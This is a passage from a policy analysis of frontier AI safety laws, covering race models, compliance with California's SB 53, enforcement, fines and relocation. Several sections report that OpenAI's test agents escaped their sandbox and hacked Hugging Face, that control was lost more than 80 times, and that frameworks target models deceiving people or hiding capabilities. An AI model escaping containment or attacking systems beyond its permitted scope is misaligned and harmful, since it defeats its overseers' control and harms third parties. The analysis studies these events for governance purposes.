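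Letting the two companies renegotiate their shares can weaken the effect without removing it. In one example from Laufer and colleagues, the generalist's share of the revenue rises from 50% to about 88% when the floor is set just below the unregulated level, and safety falls only from 0.50 to 0.49. Across 49,686 games in which customers care about performance as well as safety, they again found that floors could backfire if they were slightly too low and fell mainly on the specialist. Floors that fell about equally on both companies could benefit both.

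A floor for deployers can reduce the generalist's safety work only if the generalist would do some voluntarily, which it does in this game because customers pay for safety. A clinic would realistically pay more for a medical note-taking tool that makes fewer mistakes, but it has little reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help terrorists cause a pandemic or attack a power grid. If the developer does none of that second kind of safety work because nobody pays for it, the floor cannot reduce it. Backfiring is therefore a greater danger for ordinary product safety than for catastrophic risk, except where developers already protect against catastrophe for other reasons, such as their reputation or fear of lawsuits.

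Laufer and colleagues also assume that a specialist can make up for whatever the generalist leaves out. Real deployers can't do that for faults they can't detect. In those cases they couldn't meet a floor for deployers, which strengthens the case for regulating the developer. But the specialist in their model can buy from only one generalist. A real deployer could switch to an exempt developer or an open-weight model, and a strict rule for covered developers might lead it to do so.

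The result supports covering the developer, or the developer and deployer together, rather than the deployer alone, but it gives little guidance on how many developers to cover. A law limited to five developers would follow that advice only for products built on those developers' models.

### Does a duty on the leader shrink its lead?

The developers in the network all start in equal positions, and the generalist has no rivals, so neither model addresses the most common political objection to concentrated duties, that they slow down the leaders and help the companies or countries behind them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, have cited the risk of falling behind competitors. It also warns that such reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they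 thought the alternative was letting competitors get ahead.

A 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, restated in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), makes the objection precise. Each company has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (certain disaster) and 1 (no risk of disaster). Safety work slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's payoff equals its safety level, because that is its chance of surviving to enjoy the prize. A loser gets (1 − e) times the winner's safety level, where e, or *enmity*, measures how bad losing is compared with a disaster. At e = 1, a company considers losing as bad as a disaster.

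Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The runner-up will keep cutting its safety to win until winning is worth no more to it than losing, which happens when its safety level reaches (1 − e) times the leader's. To stay in front, the leader can afford a safety level of at most

Δ / e,

or 1 if its lead is at least as large as e. If the lead is 0.6 and enmity is 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75, leaving a 25% chance of disaster. If paperwork and delays then cost the leader 0.2 of capability, its lead shrinks to 0.4, its safety level falls to 0.5 and the chance of disaster doubles.

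A rule that directly required more safety would do even more damage if it covered only the leader. Suppose the law required a safety level of 0.9 from the leader and nothing from the runner-up. The runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.3. Winning would be worth almost 0.3 to it and losing only 0.18, so it would cut its safety to that level and win. The chance of disaster would rise from 25% to about 70%.

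If the law instead required a safety level of 0.9 from both, the leader would keep its advantage and the chance of disaster would be 10% at most. Even requiring a level of 0.5 from the runner-up alone would help, because the leader could then choose a level of 1 and still win. The worst rule here is one that binds the leader but not its closest rival.

These calculations assume that the leader already chooses as much safety as its lead allows. If it underestimates the danger and chooses 0.4 when its lead allows 0.75, a duty of up to 0.75 makes the race safer and the leader still wins. Supporters of frontier regulation generally believe that companies do underestimate the danger and choose too little safety. They can accept the model and still favour a duty on the leader, provided it isn't too demanding.

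A narrow gap between rivals can also be dangerous in other models, but how often varies. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) studies subsidies that bring rivals' capabilities closer together. Closer rivals cut corners if safety measures greatly reduce performance, but stay careful even when nearly level if the reduction is small. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), in a review of recent work, reports a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that a more fragmented industry puts more of a fixed pool of resources into speed. If duties on the leaders moved business to many smaller companies, the industry could shift resources toward speed in this way even if nobody overtook the leaders.

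The effect on a front-runner's chance of winning also depends on the size of its lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a formula for that chance if the front-runner stops while the laggard keeps racing. With the paper's values for racing and pausing, stopping has the same effect as losing 0.15 units of lead. If the formula's measure of technological uncertainty is 0.2, a figure chosen here for illustration, stopping reduces the chance of winning from 68% to 50% for a front-runner with a lead of 0.15, but by less than a percentage point for one with a lead of 1. A safety duty is usually much lighter than a complete stop, so its effect on a front-runner with a large lead should be very small.

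### Facts that would decide between the predictions

The race argument depends first on who the leader's nearest rival is. The American frontier laws probably cover all five leading US companies on roughly equal terms, and a duty that slows OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alike leaves their order unchanged. The relevant lead is over the strongest developer outside the rules. For an American law, that is probably a Chinese company, perhaps four to seven months behind in cyberattack capability.

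The duties may use up little of that time. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that the case for sacrificing regulation to speed assumes that rules cause a delay large enough to matter, that removing them produces a lasting lead, and that the lead adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. The first assumption looks weak for publishing a risk framework, which a separate team can write while researchers keep working. It is stronger for a compulsory 30-day review before release. If all development stopped during the review, the company would lose between a seventh and a quarter of a lead of four to seven months. But development would probably continue, and the company would lose sales instead of research time. Developers could settle much of this disagreement by publishing how many days each duty added to a release and whether training continued in the meantime.

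Slowing the leading developers may also slow their followers. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models two competing countries, finds that a follower closes the gap faster when it relies little on technology spreading from the leader. If uncovered developers learn mainly from the covered ones' published methods and released models, slowing the leaders will slow them too, and the lead will shrink less than the race argument predicts. If they do most of their own research, the lead will shrink by the full delay.

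Companies can also respond to a rival's restraint only if they can see it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), companies see a rival's internal capabilities only after a delay. This makes it harder for them to keep to a slower pace, because each may suspect that the other is secretly ahead. Reports on internal use could reduce this suspicion among covered developers if the government shared some of what it learned, but an uncovered rival's capabilities would remain hidden.

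The network model's prediction depends on whether developers outside the rules copy safety practices or only capabilities. The little evidence available, such as Kimi K3's weak safeguards against cyberattacks, is discouraging. But Kimi K3 is only one model, and its developer, Moonshot, had almost no time to react to laws that were a few months old. A better test would track developers outside the rules for several years and check whether they adopt risk frameworks, safety testing and stronger safeguards after their covered rivals do. If they do so mainly when they want to sell to the same large customers, commercial pressure may be spreading these practices, and a law could strengthen that pressure through procurement rules. If they don't adopt these practices, the network model gives little reason to expect duties on five companies to change anyone else's behaviour.

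Testing the backfiring result requires evidence from developers whose customers face new duties. Colorado's new law will offer a chance to gather some from January 2027, when its duties for deployers begin. Researchers could compare how much testing and documentation developers provide for products sold there before and after that date. A fall would suggest that developers are leaving the work to their customers. This evidence would be limited, though, because the law also puts duties on developers, which makes it closer to a rule for both groups than a rule for deployers alone.

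## Do the covered developers comply?

In the race models, a developer with a legal duty to be careful always complies. A real company can publish a safety plan and ignore it, or follow the plan fully without making its models any less dangerous. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and most of the evidence from almost a year of the law is about whether companies publish their plans. Outsiders know much less about whether companies follow them, and nobody has yet shown that the law made any company safer.

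### Publishing and reporting under SB 53

The five companies that probably fall in California's heavier tier (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) had all published some kind of safety framework before SB 53 took effect. Cal OES, the state emergency office that receives reports under the law, acknowledges in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* that the major developers already did this, but adds that not all developers report consistently or in enough detail.

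SB 53's main addition was to make a large developer's framework binding. The developer must review its framework at least once a year and faces a penalty for a materially false statement about its compliance, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The developer may still rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

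Reporting incidents to the government was newer. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no information on any framework at OpenAI for reporting serious incidents. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in danger. These reports are confidential, and the emergency office's first summary to the California Legislature is not due until January 2027, so the public does not know how many reports developers filed in 2026, if any.

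### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation came within six weeks. In early February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework calls for extra safeguards at that level, to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

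OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk comes together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. Based on its tests and the judgment of its internal Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI had concluded that the model lacked such autonomy. But it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing long tasks alone. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found them unambiguous.

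The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. OpenAI wrote the commitment, interpreted it and judged whether the model met its conditions. An independent auditor with access to the tests could have settled much of the argument, but SB 53 does not require one. The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published the framework and the safety report, though outsiders could not fully check compliance from those documents.

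### An attack that fell outside the law

The attack on Hugging Face in July was the most serious known incident at a covered developer in SB 53's first year, and OpenAI apparently had no duty to report it. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

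OpenAI could therefore comply fully with the reporting duty while hundreds of its agents were breaking into another company. That is a poor result even by the law's own aims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risk before lawmakers commit to stricter rules. In July the evidence came from the victim, which detected the intrusion, shut it down and told the public before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own tests.

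The gap comes partly from how the law is worded. The FRONTIER Act's definition includes loss of control without requiring an injury, so the same attack would probably be reportable under it. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would also have applied earlier in a model's life than SB 53, which mostly concentrates on deployment. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the duties SB 1047 would have imposed before training began, including cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut the model down completely. It also lists annual independent audits and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

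A report would still have left questions open. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws do not specify what investigation must follow an incident or what evidence the developer must keep. If a company deletes its agents' logs after a month, an investigator who arrives later has only the company's account to rely on.

California turned to general law instead. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI about other incidents (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). On 16 November he sued the company under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which apply to businesses of every size and are not specific to AI (California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, first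 page). The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed signs over several weeks that agents had escaped, and misled the public about how closely it supervised them.

The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more often than it had disclosed publicly. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state accuses the company of stonewalling the investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI answers that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. It says it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered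 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

Even if the figure of 80 is right, it doesn't show whether SB 53 made testing safer. Nobody has a comparable count for 2025, and the models have become much more capable since. Better monitoring would also raise the count. The improvements that OpenAI lists came after a public disaster and a state investigation, and would very probably have happened without SB 53.

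In August OpenAI, which had opposed California's 2024 bill, asked the state to strengthen its law by requiring monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. On 18 November the state published recommendations that go much further. They would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout development, widen incident reporting and let officials order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

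### Signatures in Brussels and Washington

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers more detailed guidance, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers must meet their duties under the AI Act whether or not they sign the code. Following it is a recognised way to show that they do, and a company that refuses to sign must show it by other means.

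Of the five American companies at the frontier, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers severe risks. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were also among the first signatories, but no Chinese developer was.

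These signatures are evidence of little more than willingness. The European Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself and fine a developer that gives misleading answers. The information requests it made that month begin this process and are not findings against anyone. They may eventually provide more evidence about compliance than SB 53's filings, because the Commission can compare a company's confidential safety reports with the company's other records.

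The American federal government has accepted voluntary commitments from AI companies. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on what he calls "super intelligence". The companies' signatories were OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The companies promised to maintain "robust internal controls", and an Associated Press report listed an external auditor and a board committee among the commitments. The accord sets no penalty for breaking it.

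Voluntary promises can have legal consequences. California's case against OpenAI alleges in part that the company's public assurances about safety were deceptive. A developer that advertises controls under the accord but doesn't have them could face the same kind of claim, even if no frontier-safety law covers it.

### How companies score on their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies' disclosures against eight commitments from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it. The companies that signed first, mostly leading developers, scored higher on average than those that joined later.

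This method measures disclosure more than conduct. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose how scores zero. The leaders' advantage is also hard to interpret, since they have more staff to write safety documents and the White House drew up the commitments in discussions with them. The scores do suggest that extending a disclosure duty to later entrants would reveal more information that isn't already public.

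The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades AI companies about twice a year. Its experts base the grades on evidence about indicators ranging from risk assessments to plans for controlling very capable systems. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies received a D or lower. They included Meta and xAI, which scored about the same as the Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek.

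California's law therefore covers companies on both sides of the gap in these grades. If SB 53 works, the grades of Meta and xAI should move closer to those of the three leaders over the next few editions, and away from those of the Chinese companies. A small change would be weak evidence of the law's effect, because the grades depend on expert judgement and the institute has a point of view.

Recommendations in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) suggest that even the top scorers have moved backwards on some points. The index praises Anthropic's evaluations and commitment to outside audits, and OpenAI's external testing. But it asks Anthropic to restore its promises to pause development, and OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. According to KQED, the index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all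 weakened or abandoned promises to pause development when a model approached certain red lines.

### Have the leading developers gone back on their word?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) similarly claims in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that all three leading developers have retreated from their safety promises or "worked around" them in the past two years. ARI does not list instances. It presumably means Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, since its later blueprint mentions their proposals for federal law together.

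The evidence is clearest for Anthropic. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, the company promised to pause training more capable models if it did not have adequate safeguards ready. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version also introduced public roadmaps for safety work and regular risk reports, so Anthropic now discloses more than before.

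A serious argument for the change is that, as in the race models, a careful company that stops alone may lose the lead to a less careful one. But rivals at the frontier are often close together, so Anthropic may rarely have a lead it considers significant. A promise to pause only when it has such a lead could be very hard to trigger.

OpenAI's record also supports ARI. When it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is weaker evidence because it depends on how one reads an unclear sentence, but OpenAI at least worked around the stricter reading by resolving the ambiguity in its own favour when it released the model.

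The case against Google is the weakest. In February 2025 Google DeepMind added a large escape clause to its Frontier Safety Framework, saying that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. However, Google had called the first version of the framework exploratory, so it is debatable whether it had made a firm promise.

ARI's claim holds up reasonably well, though "worked around" has to be read broadly to fit Google's case. All three companies also make some of their caution depend on what their rivals do, in much the same way. Each would presumably find a strict promise easier to keep if the law imposed it on all of them.

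### Why a few companies should be easier to hold to the rules

A regulator that oversees five companies deals with each of them repeatedly. Suppose a developer could save $30 million by skipping a required test. If officials found out, they would inspect the company more closely for five years, which would cost it $5 million a quarter, or $100 million in total. The developer should therefore run the test if the chance of discovery is above 30%. An agency with five companies to watch might detect skipped tests that often, as the staffing figures for bank supervisors suggest. An agency with a thousand might visit each company once in ten years, so the threat of closer inspection would mean little.

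Breaches at famous companies also attract attention. The Midas Project compared GPT-5.3-Codex with OpenAI's framework within days of the model's release. A watchdog group or newspaper seems very unlikely to do the same for the two-hundredth largest developer. SB 53 relies heavily on this kind of scrutiny. Because the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, enforcement depends on media reports, insider tips and the attorney general's suspicions, according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025).

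Insiders matter most for checking whether developers comply before they release a model. California's SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic risks, gives those employees the right to sue, and requires a channel for internal reports. It also bans contracts that would stop them from going to the attorney general or federal authorities.

Many people at a large company might notice a breach. If 200 employees know about one and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. If only ten of them have legal protection and the others stay silent, it falls to about 10%. The chance of a report therefore depends heavily on which employees the law protects. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed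 the definition of a protected employee. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains training machines and notices agents reaching the internet may not qualify.

Auditors can look for problems that no employee reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended outside evaluation together with whistleblower protection and incident reporting. SB 53 adopted whistleblower protection and incident reporting but did not make evaluation compulsory. California has since begun to provide for outside evaluation. SB 813, which the governor recently signed, creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

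The FRONTIER Act would go further for the largest companies, whose verifiers could see unredacted records at any time. A large developer would also have to publish a redacted version of its annual compliance audit and send it to the federal attorney general and to any state attorney general who asks for such reports. A lenient federal administration therefore could not withhold the results. State attorneys general could also enforce the penalties.

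### Where small numbers do not help

Having so few developers also makes an auditor dependent on its clients. If two verification organisations divide five developers evenly between them, each developer provides about 40% of a verifier's income, and losing one client could ruin the business. An accounting firm with 500 clients risks less by offending one. ARI's blueprint would send all fees through a fund that the regulator administers, cap the share of a verifier's revenue that may come from one developer, and rotate both verifiers and government examiners. A verifier with only two clients could not meet a cap of, say, 20%, so ARI proposes adjusting the cap to the size of the market. ARI also concedes that no healthy market for verification exists yet.

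Experts are also scarce, and they move between the companies and the people who oversee them. One member of the writing group for the Carnegie report on implementing SB 53 has since joined California's emergency office, and another has joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who was on the report's advisory group, is now at OpenAI. These moves are not improper, and a regulator needs people who understand the laboratories. But officials who expect to work with the same few companies for the rest of their careers have a reason to stay on good terms with them.

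Repeated contact can also teach companies to disclose less. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, and Meta has since disclosed one. Google DeepMind and xAI may have had none, or may have chosen not to disclose them. OpenAI was then sued, and the lawsuit cites its own disclosures. The state says the real problem is how much the company withheld. Disclosing a failure should not free a company from liability, but a rival watching the case might conclude that silence is safer unless the law requires reporting. ARI would protect developers from penalties for a truthful disclosure alone, while leaving them liable for the conduct they disclose.

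When one developer weakens its safety promises, close rivals can see it and do the same. Some have written that possibility into their own policies. A regulator that enforces only what each company has promised cannot stop this, because every company is free to promise less.

### What a breach would cost

Fines have to be large relative to the company to have much effect. The table shows the maximum fine for a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue and for one with $500 million, the threshold for California's heavier duties.

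| Rule | Maximum penalty for the larger company | Share of $40B revenue | Share of $500M revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1M | 0.0025% | 0.2% |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting a year | $365M | 0.9% | 73% |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order for 45 days | $450M | 1.1% | 90% |
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | $1.2B | 3% | About 3% |

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in every 13 minutes or so. That is negligible for the companies the law mainly targets, although a developer can commit more than one violation. SB 1047 would have tied the maximum penalty to the cost of the computing power used in training, at 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For the $139 million training run estimated earlier, the maximums would be about $14 million and $42 million.

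The FRONTIER Act's penalties accumulate daily while a violation lasts, up to $1 million a day for ordinary duties and $10 million a day for breaching an emergency order. Wilfully breaching such an order would also be a crime. Because the maximum is a fixed sum, it is a much heavier burden for smaller companies. A developer with $17 million in annual revenue, just enough for the "large" tier, could in theory owe more than 20 times its revenue for one violation that lasted a year. Courts could impose less than the maximum, but the EU's percentage adjusts to revenue automatically.

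Whether a fine deters a company depends on how much the company saves by breaking the rule. Suppose a safety test would delay a product by 30 days, and the product earns $10 billion a year. The delay would cost about $820 million in sales. Even if the company were sure to be fined, $1 million would not outweigh that loss, and neither would $30 million for 30 days of violation under the FRONTIER Act. The EU's $1.2 billion fine would deter the company if it thought the chance of paying was above about 68%. This example overstates the savings, because many customers would buy the product a month later. But it suggests that American fines alone would not persuade a large developer to accept a long delay.

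Court orders may matter more than fines. Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI would owe $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, and could owe far more if it counted every person the company had misled. The suit also asks a judge to make OpenAI monitor its agents, secure its testing environments, and surrender profits from the practices at issue. Unlike any fine under SB 53, an order to change how OpenAI tests models would affect its work every day.

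### Do these rules reward modest plans?

Under SB 53 a company is liable for breaking its own framework, so every specific promise creates a risk. A developer that promises to stop training when a model scores above 50% on a named test can clearly break that promise, whereas it could almost never break a promise to "consider appropriate measures". Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law's demands as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly concludes that SB 53 provides disclosure of intentions when catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance.

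In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its more ambitious Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. This may be a sensible legal arrangement, and the voluntary policy can go beyond what the law requires, but California may not be able to enforce the stronger promises. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. It gave competition as the reason, and there is no evidence that fear of liability played a part.

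Ambitious promises can win over cautious customers, recruits and legislators, and the Future of Life Institute's grades make a vague plan mildly embarrassing. But these incentives existed before SB 53 and did not prevent the retreats of the past two years.

A minimum standard deals with the problem more directly. The FRONTIER Act would give the new Under Secretary 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. ARI would have the government update the minimum regularly and never lower it. ARI would also let a company's stronger practice become the basis for the next minimum, which could tempt a developer to hide how much it could do for safety, or to advertise a measure its rivals would struggle to match.

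Until there is a minimum, researchers could check whether companies are making their plans more modest by comparing their frameworks from before and after January 2026 and counting the commitments precise enough for an outsider to identify a breach. The institute has already asked Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with numbers. If precise commitments become rarer at the covered companies, SB 53 may be encouraging them to promise less, though competition could have the same effect. Developers just below the revenue threshold would make a useful comparison, because they face the same competition but have no legal duty to publish a framework.

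## When do developers, products or customers move beyond the rules?

A company can legally avoid a duty it finds too expensive by relocating its development, staff or legal seat to a place where the duty does not apply, or by withholding a product from the market that imposes it. Customers may also move to a competitor the law does not cover, which is called displacement and is not the company's choice. Relocation, withholding and displacement happen under different conditions, although opponents of regulation often describe them all as driving AI away.

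A developer relocates when moving would free it from the rules and cost less than complying. It withholds a product from a market when complying would cost more than the product would earn there. Customers switch when they can get a product outside the rules that suits them better, even after allowing for the trouble of switching.

### What the duty is attached to

The risk of relocation depends mostly on what makes a government's law apply to a company. The law can apply to companies that develop models in the government's territory, or to companies that sell there, wherever they develop their models.

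A hypothetical company earns $2 billion a year in profit from one country's market. Complying with that country's safety law would cost it $100 million a year, while moving its development abroad would cost $60 million, including new offices and the loss of staff who refuse to move. Its yearly profit from the market would be as follows.

| Company's choice | Duty on developing there | Duty on selling there |
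|---|---|---|
| Stay and comply | $1.90B | $1.90B |
| Move development abroad and keep selling | $1.94B | $1.84B |
| Move development abroad and stop selling | −$0.06B | −$0.06B |

If the duty applies to development, the company moves and gains $40 million a year. The country loses the jobs, and the duty no longer covers the company, but residents go on using the same model. If the duty applies to sales, the company would have to comply even after moving, so it would stay even if moving were free. It could escape the duty only by no longer selling in the country, which would mean giving up $2 billion to save $100 million.

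How much a government can demand therefore depends on whether the duty applies to development or sales. In this example, the company leaves once a duty on development costs it more than $60 million a year, but it stays in the market until a duty on sales costs it more than $2 billion.

That limit is much lower for a small market. If a state yields only $40 million in profit, the company would rather leave than spend $100 million on rules unique to that state. But if the state copies rules that the company already follows in California, the extra cost is close to zero and the company stays. A small state can therefore regulate frontier developers with little risk that they leave, if its requirements match those of a large state.

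The EU's AI Act can apply to AI systems offered in the EU even when the provider is established elsewhere, as *EADC* (2026), a study of how well language models comply with regulation, notes. The FRONTIER Act's phrase "in interstate or foreign commerce" is similarly broad. American states can also sometimes set conditions on how companies elsewhere make products sold there. In 2023 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states. That decision doesn't settle every challenge to a state AI law.

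A law that applies only to companies selling in the country would miss a laboratory that sells nothing. Such a laboratory could still train a dangerous model, use it internally and have an accident like the one at Hugging Face. A law aimed at those accidents also needs to cover companies that develop models in the country, even though they could move to escape it. Rules based on sales are also weak against open-weight models published abroad, and against companies with no staff or assets in the country, from which the government would struggle to collect a fine.

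### Complying for one market only

Some duties let a company follow the rules in one market and carry on as before in the others. For example, it can show a warning only to European users or switch off a feature for them. X, which supplied training data for the Grok models, did this after Ireland's Data Protection Commission took it to court. It agreed to permanently stop using EU users' public posts to train Grok, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. The agreement left X free to use everyone else's posts.

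A company will split its product this way if maintaining a separate version costs less than the sales it would lose by selling the restricted version everywhere. Suppose a law requires a model to refuse certain cybersecurity requests, and applying the same refusals in other countries would lose the company $30 million a year in sales. The company will restrict the model only where the law requires it if a separate version costs $10 million a year to maintain, but will sell the restricted version everywhere if it costs $50 million.

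Developers can fairly easily vary a model's refusals by customer, because they can add or remove many of them without retraining the model. They have already done this for British and American government testers, who used American models with the safeguards switched off.

Duties on training are much harder to confine to one market, because a developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere. If one country's law requires tests during training, customers in every country will use the tested model. Duties to protect the weights are also hard to confine, because a thief who can't reach a company's guarded European copy could steal an identical, unguarded copy in America.

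A developer could avoid this by training a second model outside the rules. By the earlier estimate, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million in rented computing power, so the second run alone would cost more than the $100 million the developer was trying to save. A second model would not help if the law covers everything a company trains, as an entity-based rule can. It would be cheaper to sell only an older or smaller model in the regulated market, which is a form of withholding.

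### Threats to leave California and Europe

The best-known threat of relocation concerned SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed duties before training began. In a letter that August, OpenAI warned that the bill would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". The letter did not commit the company to leaving, but Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation* cited an unnamed person who said that OpenAI had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices because of regulatory uncertainty.

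Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called the claim that companies would leave California a "tired argument", Fortune (2024) reported, because the bill would still apply to companies that served Californians from elsewhere. He made the same point in a letter replying to OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. If Wiener read his bill correctly, moving its head office to Texas would have cost OpenAI money without changing its duties. An engineer might still have left to work for a small company outside the rules, but that is a different claim from companies leaving.

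Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so nobody knows which companies would have left California because of it. SB 53 provides a weaker test because its duties are lighter. None of the five companies it probably covers has publicly said that it moved because of the law, and OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. Elon Musk announced in July 2024 that SpaceX and X would move their headquarters to Texas, but he blamed a Californian law about pupils' gender identity, so a count of departures from California could overstate the effect of AI rules unless it accounts for the reason for each move.

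Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a more direct threat in May 2023. He told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Within days he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI later opened an office in Dublin and signed the EU's code of practice.

Both episodes suggest that legislators should give little weight to a threat to relocate if the company risks nothing by making it, but they are poor evidence that relocation never happens. If the report was accurate, the paused office talks are an example of a slower kind of relocation, in which a company keeps its existing staff in place and puts its next team somewhere else. Outsiders would rarely notice this, and the company would have several reasons for the choice.

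Companies that dislike a state law can also challenge it in court. xAI and the U.S. Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the legislature rewrote the law before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The state also faced other pressures, so the suits may not have been decisive.

Suing is usually a better choice for a company than moving. If a lawsuit costs $5 million and has a 10% chance of ending a duty that costs $100 million a year, it saves an expected $10 million in the first year alone. The company also keeps its offices and can still move if it loses. A legislature that chooses the sales hook should therefore expect more lawsuits than departures.

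Companies also threaten to withdraw services from individual states. Keith reported that Matt Schruers argued at the Washington panel on 1 December that conflicting state rules would burden smaller businesses most and could lead some services to withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult. Withdrawal is plausible for a small company facing 20 different sets of rules, but much less so for the five large companies above the frontier laws' revenue thresholds, whose duties in California and New York are similar.

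### Products withheld from Europe

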